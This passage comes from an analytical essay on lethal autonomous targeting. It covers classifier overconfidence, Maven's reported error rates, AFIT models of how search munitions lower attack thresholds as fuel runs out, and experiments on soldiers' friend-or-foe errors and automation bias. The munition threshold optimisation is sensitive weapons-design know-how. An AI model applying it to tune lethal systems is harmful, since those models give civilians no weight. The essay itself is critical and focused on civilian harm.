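The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change did the most harm. Simpson also gave no sample size or false alarm rate. The case is still useful because it shows that a military system's confidence can fail to match its accuracy, and because the change in viewing angle was ordinary. Any drone that flies over a target instead of past it changes the angle in much the same way.

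Engineers call a model calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. About 90 per cent of the objects that a calibrated model scores at 0.90 are what the model labels them. Training usually pushes the score for the correct label towards 1 on the training images, but this doesn't ensure that the score will drop for an image unlike any of them. A model that is well calibrated in the desert can therefore be badly calibrated in the snow.

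This undermines the threshold. Suppose operators consider a wrong attack four times as bad as a miss, and therefore choose a threshold of 0.80. If only 25 per cent of objects that score 0.90 are really targets, the munition makes three wrong attacks for every right one, as though the operators had chosen a lower threshold. That threshold would make sense only to someone who considered a miss at least three times as bad as a wrong attack, which is nearly the reverse of the operators' view.

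Overconfidence also changes what happens when evidence gets worse. The road munition in the earlier example ended up attacking almost nothing because its threshold accounted for the loss of sensitivity. With overconfident software, the scores do not reflect that loss, so the munition keeps attacking.

### Objects that are not on the list

Many classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes. The Modern War Institute (2026) compares machine learning to how small children learn about vehicles. A one-year-old calls every truck or van a car, but by age three, after seeing more examples, may know particular brands and models. Software with a fixed list keeps making the one-year-old's mistake with any type of object its developers left out, because it can only label the object as one of the classes on the list.

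A classifier might have only three classes: tank, rocket launcher and army truck. If its camera picks up a combine harvester, the software gives each class a raw score for how well the harvester matches it, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual method raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of all three.

| Class | Raw score | Confidence |
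|---|---|---|
| Tank | 3 | 84% |
| Rocket launcher | 1 | 11% |
| Army truck | 0 | 4% |

The software labels the harvester a tank with 84 per cent confidence, which is above the 80 per cent needed to allow an attack. The percentage depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, so it shows only that "tank" fits much better than the other two classes. An object with raw scores of 13, 11 and 10 would also get 84 per cent, even though it matched all three classes far more strongly than the harvester did.

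Designers can add a class for "none of these", or score each class separately so that every score can be low at once. Both measures help when an unfamiliar object resembles the harmless objects in the training images, but they don't guarantee a low score for an object unlike those images, and no training set contains everything that might appear on a road. A system can also abstain when an object is unfamiliar, but it needs a reliable way to detect this, which the confidence score may not provide.

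Recognition software can also misidentify an object that is on its list if the object looks strange enough. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven's early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia, and the next year in Afghanistan they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. A human analyst would reject the first label because buses do not fly, but a classifier that uses only shape and texture cannot make that check.

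### Maven against human analysts

Public accuracy figures for military recognition software are scarce, and Maven's are the best known. The earliest come from a 2017 trial in the Middle East, when analysts used the software on video from a small ScanEagle drone. UAS Vision reported that after a few days it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to about 80 per cent just over a week into the trial, after several software updates, but both figures are for video from one drone in one region.

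In 2024 Bloomberg reported tests in which the Maven software correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises that report, notes that the training data was heavily skewed towards deserts and that the software's success rate dropped in other environments. Bloomberg reported that in snow it correctly identified tanks about 30 per cent of the time.

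These figures are out of date and were always hard to interpret. "Correct 60 per cent of the time" might mean that the software found 60 per cent of the tanks, or that 60 per cent of the objects it labelled as tanks were tanks. According to the Wire China interview, the Maven team struggled for years to compare software with people because it had no baseline for human accuracy. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search far more territory than any analyst and pass what it finds to a person for checking.

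*Point, click, destroy* gives a more informative figure, the number of false alarms. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would yield about 1,000 false detections. If the area contained 50 real targets and the software found 30 of them, only 3 per cent of its detections would be real. An analyst at a headquarters can discard most of the false ones, but nobody would do this for a munition that acted on each detection.

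The system has changed a great deal since. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington research institute, reports that the software drew on 179 sources of data in 2024 and uses more today, and that people still check the labels the AI assigns. It describes performance as dramatically better than in the army exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figures. It does report that about 20 people in those exercises matched the output of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. This comparison measures productivity and gives little indication of how many of the targets were correct.

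Manson is less positive about accuracy. The United States began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, but she told The Wire China that even with this enormous amount of data, accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". Most of the public evidence on Maven comes from her interviews, so articles that repeat the same figures do not independently confirm them.

### What a picture cannot show

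Some of the most important facts about a possible target do not appear in an image of it. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

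If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it. A sharper picture would have shown the same car, and three men in a car near a raid could be fighters or neighbours. With the same camera at the same moment, d' (signal detection theory's measure of how well two categories can be told apart) may be high for tanks and cars but close to zero for fighters and labourers.

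More training data does not solve this, because people have to label it. They can agree that a picture shows a tank, but they cannot agree that a man beside a pickup truck is a fighter unless they know something about him that the picture leaves out. Software trained on their guesses will reproduce them, including the biased ones.

A weapon's sensor may be the wrong kind to detect visible signs of surrender or injury. A thermal camera records temperature, not colour, so a white flag looks like any other piece of cloth and a red cross painted on an ambulance can disappear. A wounded soldier lying still in a ditch may have the same heat pattern as a sniper lying just as still. Telling them apart might take a minute of watching or a voice calling out, but a munition that is already diving can't wait for either.

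Even the way software marks its detections can hide important details. In the interview with Hendrix, Manson recalls a debate over whether Maven should outline a person with a box or cover them with a coloured blob. The blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

### More sensors, more data and newer models

Defenders of the technology reply that these are early problems and that people make mistakes too. They have good examples. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes a raid in Maven's early days in which an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed, even though more than half of its detections at the time were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* describes a planned drone strike in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected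 him in under a second.

The shepherd is an important case because here a detection would protect a civilian, and a false alarm would only make someone look again.

Combining sensors also improves accuracy. Radar works through cloud and darkness, and a thermal camera can pick out a warm engine under thin cover. If two sensors each have a d' of 1 and make unrelated errors, the best combination has a d' of about 1.4. When targets and non-targets are equally common, this raises the share of correct answers from 69 to 76 per cent. A third such sensor raises it to 81 per cent.

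Combining sensors helps less if they make the same errors. A decoy with the right shape and a metal skin may fool both radar and a camera, and neither can distinguish a truck requisitioned by the military from a civilian one. The extra sensors must also survive. Maven's many sources of data feed a headquarters with working communications, whereas a small munition under jamming may have only one camera and the data its operators loaded before launch. The units that most need extra sensors are the first to lose them to attrition.

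Training on more data has worked where the military could get it, but it has been slow and expensive. *Point, click, destroy* reports that a single algorithm can require up to 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that the Maven team reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Hard drives on American submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after every mission until the team persuaded the navy to share the recordings. Data on an enemy's newest vehicles is even harder to collect before a war because the enemy hides them.

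It is unclear whether better recognition has saved civilians overall. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Better detection might have shown the children near the car, but it would not have shown that the driver, whose movements that day had helped make analysts suspicious, worked for an aid organisation. In *Maven's dawn*, which looks at an earlier period, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that the introduction of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose, but the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the increase does not show that the software was to blame.

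Newer models will probably recognise tanks in snow far better than Maven did in 2022, but people involved in American planning for a Pacific war have suggested to Manson that they could use software in some places before it is that good. In her conversation with Bateman, she describes the argument that once commercial ships have had time to leave an area, it may be enough for an algorithm to detect that something is there, even if it cannot tell which ship it is. In Johnson's terms, the weapon would need only to detect its target, which it can do from much farther away and with a much worse image. It would then be unable to distinguish a fishing boat stranded by a broken engine from any other vessel in the area.

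## What running out of time, weapons or ammunition does to the decision to attack

A loitering munition that dives on a tractor destroys itself, so it can't go on to find the tank its operators sent it to attack. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) distinguishes such weapons by the fact that every attack, right or wrong, uses up the munition. A wrong attack therefore harms whatever the munition hits and also ends its chance of finding a real target. Less is lost later in the flight, because a munition with half a minute of battery left is less likely to find the tank than one with half an hour left.

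Jacques taught at the US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), where staff and students spent several years modelling how such a munition should search and when it should attack. In one of his examples, a munition searches 50 square kilometres for a single target, recognises the target 80 per cent of the time and destroys 80 per cent of the targets it attacks. With nothing around to confuse it, it succeeds 64 per cent of the time. By his formula, the success rate falls to about 50 per cent if there are enough confusing objects to draw one wrong attack per 100 square kilometres, and to 13 per cent if there are enough to draw one per 10 square kilometres.

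The rate of wrong attacks depends on the place as well as the software. Jacques expects it to be much lower for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway junction.

### The chance of reaching the target first

*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) models one munition that sweeps an area once at constant speed. The area contains one stationary target, equally likely to be anywhere in it, and randomly scattered false targets. Kish's dissertation, *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (2005), counts decoys, objects of little value and non-combatants as false targets. The munition attacks the first object it declares a target. If it declares none, it destroys itself at the end of the flight.

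Let h be the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and N the average number of false targets on the route. If the munition could keep flying after each attack, it would make Nf wrong attacks on average. Its chance of covering a fraction s of the route without a wrong attack is e^(−Nfs). Averaging this over every position the target might have gives the chance that the munition is still flying when it gets there. Multiplying by the hit rate gives:

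chance of attacking the target = h × (1 − e^(−Nf)) ÷ (Nf)

The munition attacks nothing if it misses the target and also ignores every false target, which has a probability of (1 − h) × e^(−Nf). In every other case it attacks a false target:

chance of attacking a false target = 1 − chance of attacking the target − (1 − h) × e^(−Nf)

Kish and colleagues relate the hit rate h to the false alarm rate f by f = h ÷ (c − (c − 1)h), where c measures sensor quality and is 1 for a useless sensor. Their main example uses c = 100, roughly a d' of 2.6, and a 30-minute flight past an average of 25 false targets.

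| Constant threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Attacks the target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting with no cap | 72.3% | 2.5% | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% |
| Best setting with false target attacks capped at 20% | 56.3% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 20% | 31.7% |
| Attack everything | 100% | 100% | 4% | 96% | 0% |

With no cap, the best threshold is one that misses more than a quarter of the targets the weapon meets, because a lower threshold would waste more munitions before they reached a target. Attacking everything is a very poor policy for a weapon with one warhead and a long route, even if its operators care nothing about civilians.

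The error rates are still high. If an army sent 100 of these munitions down 100 separate roads with no cap, about 53 would attack a real target and 32 would attack a false one. With a worse sensor (c = 10, or a d' of about 1.4), a munition at the best setting given by the formulas would attack the target 20 per cent and a false target 69 per cent of the time.

A munition does better when it has many targets to choose from. In a second scenario, the route crosses about 5 targets and 50 false targets. With the best constant setting, the munition attacks a target 79.3 per cent of the time and a false target 16.1 per cent of the time, although its hit rate is only 51 per cent. It can pass over a doubtful tank because it will probably meet another.

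### "Go for broke"

The threshold can change during the flight. With no cap, the only harm from a wrong attack included in the model is the loss of the munition, and with it the chance that it would have gone on to attack the real target. Under the best schedule, this chance falls from about 55 per cent at launch to zero at the end of the route. B, which combines the odds of meeting a non-target with the losses from the two errors, falls with it from about 14 to zero, so the best threshold also falls throughout the flight.

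Solving the equations for the main example gives these settings:

| Time left | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 64% | 1.7% |
| 15 minutes | 72% | 2.5% |
| 3 minutes | 87% | 6% |
| 1 minute | 92% | 11% |
| 10 seconds | 97% | 27% |
| Less than 0.7 seconds | 100% | 100% |

Kish and colleagues call the final stage, in which the munition accepts every object as a target, a "go for broke" tactic. Rosario (2007) explains in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* that "an unused munition is a wasted munition".

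This is collapse in the sense used here, and it happens even though the sensor still works. The collapse has little effect in this example because the munition has only about a one in 100 chance of passing a false target in the last 0.7 seconds. The slower decline before then has a larger effect.

The final stage can be much longer. Rosario calculates that it takes up a fraction ln(c ÷ (c − 1)) ÷ N of the flight. For a poor sensor with c = 2 (a d' of about 0.4) and 5 expected false targets, this is 14 per cent, or the last four minutes of a 30-minute flight. If the expected number of false targets for the same munition is below about 0.7, the best uncapped policy is to attack the first thing it detects after launch. Rosario takes this as a sign that nobody should launch such a munition.

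Lowering the threshold in this way achieves very little. Kish and colleagues found that the varying threshold improved the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4 per cent over the best constant one, which is less than two percentage points. With no cap, it also raised the chance of a false target attack from 31.8 to about 35 per cent. An operator could therefore use the best constant threshold and still attack the target almost as often.

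The tighter the cap on false target attacks, the closer the best schedule comes to a constant threshold, because the cap acts as a penalty on each wrong attack that still applies when the battery is running out. In most of the capped cases Rosario considers, the munition never reaches the stage of accepting everything as a target. Kish found that varying the threshold had negligible benefit in the main example once the cap was below 15 per cent.

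### Knowing when to stop searching

Varying the threshold helped far more in Kish and colleagues' third scenario, where the operators know roughly where the target is. The target has an 86 per cent chance of being within 1 kilometre of the reported point. The munition starts at that point and searches outward to 5 kilometres, over ground with five false targets per square kilometre. It would pass about 16 false targets within the first kilometre and about 390 in the whole circle.

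With no cap on the chance of attacking a false target, the best constant threshold attacks the target 61.5 per cent of the time and a false target 38.5 per cent of the time. With a 20 per cent cap, a constant threshold attacks the target only 5.7 per cent of the time, because the munition has to ignore nearly everything, including the target, to get past hundreds of false targets in the outer part of the circle.

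With a varying schedule, the munition avoids this by searching near the reported position and then, in effect, turning its sensor off, which it does sooner when the cap is tighter. Most of the benefit comes from stopping the search. According to the paper's formulas, a munition that searched only the first kilometre, with a constant threshold, could attack the target about 55 per cent of the time and stay within the 20 per cent cap.

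Running out of time doesn't always justify a lower threshold for attack. In the first two scenarios, the mix of targets and false targets is the same all along the route, but here the later part of the search offers little except false targets. A planner who gives a munition extra endurance and orders it to search until that endurance runs out may only be giving it more chances to attack the wrong thing.

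### Losses that favour firing and losses that favour waiting

Attrition can push a threshold in either direction, depending on what is running out.

An expiring battery favours firing only because the munition is worthless after the flight. A drone that could land and fly again would still have some value in its last minute, so its best threshold for attacking would not fall as far. A pilot whose drone has a nearly flat battery faces much the same choice as the software, and may lower the threshold without expressing it as a number.

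Heavy losses of one's own weapons also favour attacking, since waiting gains less when the enemy will probably shoot the munition down. The AFIT models fix the length of the flight and leave out enemy fire, but their reasoning can be extended to include it. If enemy fire halved the munition's chance of going on to attack the target, B would halve too. The best false alarm rate at launch would then rise from 1.7 to about 2.8 per cent in the main example, and from about 4 to 10 per cent with the worse sensor (c = 10). The people who launch a machine may want it to attack before the enemy destroys it, even if, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues, the machine need not protect itself.

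Losses among the soldiers a weapon protects also encourage attack, but for a different reason. They make failing to attack a real target seem worse, as they did for the road munition's operators after the ambush in the earlier example.

Scarce ammunition can favour waiting. Suppose a crew has one interceptor missile left and expects two aircraft, one after the other, each with an even chance of being hostile. The missile never misses, and the crew wants only to destroy as many hostile aircraft as possible. Saving the missile for the second aircraft gives the crew a 50 per cent chance of destroying a hostile one, so it should fire at the first aircraft only if the evidence puts the chance that it is hostile above 50 per cent. A crew with two missiles and the same single aim should fire at both aircraft, because it gains nothing by saving a missile.

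Kish reaches the same result for an aircraft with unlimited warheads. Its best policy is to attack every object it meets, because a wrong attack neither ends the search nor uses up anything scarce. Kish calls this policy impractical, but it is mathematically optimal when there is no penalty for hitting a non-target.

Under a tight cap, extra warheads may not raise the chance of attacking the target. In the main example with a 20 per cent cap, Kish's formula gives an aircraft with unlimited warheads a 47 per cent chance, compared with 48 per cent for the single-use munition. The aircraft can still make a wrong attack after hitting the target, so it needs a stricter threshold to stay within the same cap. With a 50 per cent cap, the aircraft's chance rises to 74 per cent, well above what the single-use munition can achieve.

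Kish also imagines a commander who wants a better than 50 per cent chance of attacking a target and a less than 30 per cent chance of attacking anything else. In that example, no threshold schedule achieves both with one, two, three or five warheads, and adding warheads does almost nothing to make up for the weapon's poor discrimination.

The case for saving ammunition is weaker when the first threat could destroy the defender. If the first aircraft in the earlier example sinks the crew's ship, the interceptor they saved is lost too. The 1969 paper *A Duel Involving False Targets* models this problem as a game. A defender with a limited stock of weapons meets false targets at random times and sometimes classifies them as real. An attacker knows how many weapons the defender has left and can adjust the timing of the strike as the defender uses them up. In the game, the defender is more likely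 to survive the real attack by responding to it than by holding fire.

The defender in this game has a reason to hold back, since a weapon fired at a false target is not available for the real attack, and the attacker may wait for the stock to run down. But ignoring a contact that turns out to be real lowers the defender's chance of survival. Whether a defender short of ammunition should hold fire therefore depends on how common false targets are, how reliably the defender classifies them, and how much difference a response makes. The limited stock also gives the attacker a reason to send decoys first.

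Cheap, replaceable weapons can move the threshold either way. Using one up in a wrong attack is a small loss, which brings the operators closer to Kish's case of unlimited warheads. But missing a target also matters less if another munition can search the same road an hour later, and the operators can let a munition crash in an empty field when its target is doubtful. B depends on the ratio of the losses from these two errors, so it may change little if both losses fall. If the operators count harm to bystanders as part of the loss from a wrong attack, that part stays the same however cheap the weapon becomes.

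### Several munitions, the same mistake

Sending more munitions gives an army more chances to find the target, but their errors may not be independent. If the first munition misidentifies an object, such as a trailer of about the right size and shape, the second can make the same error because the object is still there and the software is the same.

Jacques shows how this happens with three types of false target. The munition wrongly attacks the first type 5 per cent of the time, the second 10 per cent and the third 20 per cent. They make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the false targets, so the average chance of a wrong attack is 10 per cent. If one munition has wrongly declared an object a target, the object is more likely to be of the third type, so a second munition has a 14.5 per cent chance of making the same mistake. If the first munition correctly ignored the object, the second one's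 chance of error is 9.5 per cent.

This example may understate the problem because it assumes that, for a given type of object, the two munitions' errors are independent. Two copies of the same program looking at the same trailer from the same angle in the same light might agree almost every time.

The munitions' paths also affect their chance of success. Munitions that follow one another along the same route meet the same false targets in the same order before reaching the real one. If two munitions start from opposite ends, a target near either end will have few false targets between it and one of them. In Jacques's simulations, with one wrong attack expected per 20 square kilometres, two munitions succeeded 20.4 per cent of the time on the same path and 26.1 per cent on opposing paths. He recommends different approach angles and sideways gaps between the paths, so that their sensors view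 each object differently.

Jacques also simulated a rule under which a second munition had to confirm each target declaration before both attacked. At the same high rate of wrong attacks, the rule raised success on the shared path from 20.4 to 48.5 per cent. At a tenth of that rate, it lowered success from 72.3 to 70.3 per cent, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, simulated several munitions with several targets and similarly found that cooperative classification led to fewer targets killed when wrong attacks were already rare and more when they were common.

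The improvement in Jacques's simulation depends on assuming that the two munitions' errors are independent, which he says is not strictly valid. With his three types of false target, both munitions would wrongly declare the same object a target 1.45 per cent of the time, rather than the 1 per cent that independence implies. Confirmation also requires a second munition that is still flying and able to communicate, so it fails if attrition removes that munition or jamming blocks its communications.

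### What the models leave out

Civilians have no weight in the uncapped models. Kish mentions the headlines that would follow if an autonomous weapon destroyed a school bus full of children, but in the equations a bus and a plywood decoy are both false targets. They also count equally under a 20 per cent cap. Jacques's framework, by contrast, allows separate categories of non-target, including civilian vehicles, each with its own error rate. Planners could use these to estimate the expected harm to civilians, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

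Going for broke at the end of the flight results from counting an unused weapon as a waste while giving no weight to the harm done by a wrong attack. If the operators considered that harm as bad as a miss, even leaving aside the lost munition, the result would change. With 25 false targets for each real one, B would stay well above 1 until the last second, and going for broke would never be the best policy.

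The models also exclude moving targets, a problem that Kish calls "formidable". A moving truck might cross the munition's path twice or leave the area before the munition arrives, and a fixed density of false targets poorly describes a road that fills with refugees.

Even for stationary objects, the planner has to know how many false targets to expect. In the main example, a constant threshold keeps the munition's chance of a false target attack to 20 per cent when the route contains 25 false targets on average. If it contains 50 on average, the chance rises to 35 per cent with the same sensor and threshold. Rosario advises planners to overestimate the number, which makes the munition somewhat less effective but keeps it within its cap. The models also assume that the sensor's quality is known and doesn't change, so they don't cover a lens that gets dirty or a classifier used in snow for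 the first time.

These papers show what a designer could program a munition to do and why it might seem sensible in theory, but they are not evidence that any weapon in service lowers its threshold as its fuel runs out. Kish and colleagues wrote in 2005 that several types of wide area search munition were in development. Two years later, Rosario still described as "futuristic" a world in which policymakers and the public trusted such machines with lethal missions.

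## How people judge and approve targets in seconds

Militaries usually count on a person to stop the mistakes a munition would make alone. That person may be a soldier deciding whether to fire at a figure in a doorway, or an officer deciding whether to approve a strike that software has recommended. These people too work from imperfect evidence, often with only seconds to judge it and too little sleep.

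### Evidence takes time to build up

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes a model of this judgement that Canadian defence researchers developed from earlier studies. In the model, cues that someone is hostile raise a soldier's readiness to act, and cues that the person is harmless lower it. The soldier acts when readiness crosses a threshold. In Bryant's illustration, seeing a person with an AK-47 raises readiness, recognising the person as an Afghan police officer lowers it, and coming under fire pushes it over the threshold.

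A deadline forces the soldier to decide on the evidence gathered so far. Suppose each second of looking adds new evidence with a d' of 1, and the errors in one second are unrelated to those in the next. The gap between the average scores of targets and non-targets then grows in proportion to the time. Random errors partly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of the time, and so does d'. The last column assumes that targets and non-targets are equally common and that the threshold is halfway between their average scores.

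| Time to look | Sensitivity (d') | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 3 | 93% |
| 4 seconds | 2 | 84% |
| 1 second | 1 | 69% |
| A quarter of a second | 0.5 | 60% |

People given one second instead of nine lose as much sensitivity as the base gun and the road munition did in the earlier example. There the gun fired more after the loss and the munition fired less, so a short deadline does not by itself make people fire more.

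Expectations matter more under a short deadline because a glimpse, unlike a longer look, usually doesn't provide enough evidence to overturn a wrong one. A soldier who considers false alarms and misses equally bad might at first believe that half the people in a village are hostile, then come to believe that 80 per cent are. The best decision rule's false alarm rate would then rise from 7 to 15 per cent with nine seconds to look, and from 31 to 81 per cent with one second.

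Real observation is less regular than this. Staring at the same blurred shape soon stops helping, but a single moment can settle the question, such as when a man turns and what looked like a rifle on his shoulder proves to be a shovel. A soldier who waits for that moment can be killed if the object is a rifle.

### Seeing worse and shooting sooner

To explain why a hurried crew shoots more friends, we need its hit rate as well as its false alarm rate. Suppose a rested crew has a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false alarm rate of 16 per cent, which gives a d' of 2. Under pressure, the false alarm rate rises to 31 per cent. If the hit rate also rises, to 93 per cent, d' is still 2 and the crew has only lowered its threshold. If the hit rate stays at 84 per cent, d' has fallen to 1.5 and the crew has become worse at telling friends from enemies.

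A shooter may also recognise a friend correctly and fire anyway, because the hand has already begun to move. Psychologists call the ability to stop such a movement "response inhibition". Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, explain that when nearly everyone is an enemy, shooting becomes a routine that is hard to interrupt. People in experiments set up this way are often fully aware that they have seen someone they should not shoot.

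### Shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments

In *Friendly fire and the proportion of friends to foes*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) had seven university students clear a floor of a building in a small-arms simulation. *Friendly fire and the sustained attention to response task* describes two experiments, one with 13 people and one of this kind with seven, in which participants used infrared guns and research assistants played friends and foes. Participants shot more friends when a high share of the people they met were foes, and they showed a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

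These samples are tiny, and part of the effect may be sensible. A lower threshold suits a building full of enemies, but it puts each friend who walks into the room at greater risk.

Head and colleagues studied fatigue in 20 US infantrymen firing live ammunition. On one day, the soldiers spent 49 minutes pressing a button whenever they saw a digit other than 3. On another day, they spent the same time watching a documentary about trains. After each session, they shot at targets that popped up for 0.6 seconds, 25 to 100 metres away. White lines on each target showed whether to shoot it, and the soldiers were meant to shoot eight in every ten.

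The soldiers made decision errors 32 per cent of the time after the documentary and 48 per cent after the tiring task. Their aim did not change significantly, so a commander who checked only their marksmanship would have missed the problem. After the tiring task, soldiers who fired faster also fired wrongly more often, with a correlation of −0.61. After the documentary, this correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

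The rapid, regular targets probably led to more unintended shots than most patrols would. But 49 minutes of button-pressing is much less demanding than a week at the front. Head and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people on three hours of simulated sentry duty made fewer friend-or-foe errors after caffeine than after a placebo.

Expecting trouble may also lower the threshold for judging someone hostile, though the evidence is weak. Bryant reports an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a village in a video game, sometimes after reading a warning of a general threat. The warning made them more likely to report hostile people and marginally raised false alarms, but it did not significantly improve their detection of real enemies.

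In the video-game experiment discussed earlier, players became more reluctant to shoot when friends sometimes looked like enemies. Bryant cautions that they still tended to shoot more friends when the misleading feature was conspicuous.

Some people also shoot unarmed people they meet face to face. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 participants confronted role players before a course in close combat. The unarmed role players had been told to obey every command. All 24 participants fired at the armed attacker, six fired at an unarmed person who behaved aggressively, and two fired at an unarmed person who was passive.

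People may be more careful when they expect a situation to change. *Heart rate of fire* reports false alarms in about a fifth of realistic simulations that tested whether participants would shoot, but in only four of 68 simulations (6 per cent) with "fluid hostility". Participants may have watched people more closely in those simulations, but the number of errors is small and the scenarios differed in other ways.

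How bad a mistake seems to people also depends on what they know about the person at risk. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 2,204 people in five experiments whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if that would also kill a bystander. More than twice as many endorsed the bombing when they did not know who the bystander was as when they knew the bystander was an innocent civilian. In signal detection terms, poor information may reduce sensitivity and also lower the threshold for attacking further by making a wrong attack seem less bad.

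### Advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Soldiers might rely too much on aids such as a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to a transponder on a friend's helmet. If the transponder replies, the person is a friend, but if there is no reply, the person could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

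Suppose half the people ahead are enemies, the rest are friends, and one in five friends has a broken transponder. A person who does not reply then has an 83 per cent chance of being an enemy. If only one person in five is an enemy, the chance falls to 56 per cent. On a street where everyone is either an enemy or a civilian, a missing reply does not help distinguish them, because neither group carries a transponder.

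In a 2009 paper, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied trust in such an aid. They calculated the best threshold for an aid of known reliability and compared it with each participant's threshold to see who relied on the aid too much or too little. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. Those who trusted it more relied on it more, whether or not that trust was justified. When the researchers disclosed its reliability, participants relied on it appropriately.

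*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to random advice from a robot. Civilians played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

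| | University experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

In the online experiment, the robot's disagreement made people less accurate than chance. Participants could take as long as they liked to decide, so a deadline did not cause this. They had also seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible.

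A person who is right 72 per cent of the time should defer to an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time when they disagree. The online participants rated the robot as better than themselves, but they had no evidence for this because nobody told them which answers were correct. The experiment shows how much trust people may give to an untested machine when they are unsure of themselves. It is weaker evidence about trained analysts, who can usually look at the image again.

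Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries a task closer to a military one. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

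People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after getting advice from an AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare the middle group to beginners who know enough to feel confident but not enough to see the limits of their knowledge.

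Participants also switched slightly more in harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so they don't isolate the effect of time. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, where guessing between the two possible answers would average 2.5. They were nearly guessing, so they had little reason to reject advice.

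Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for civilians. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

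The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested an adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases.

This is encouraging, but the cadets were not under fire, and the result does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets had identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, although the adjusted estimates account for this. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, when more people had used AI.

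Both groups rejected correct advice and kept their own answer about equally often. Kahn and colleagues count such rejections as algorithm aversion, but their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. They cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who rejected their system's correct identification of an airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

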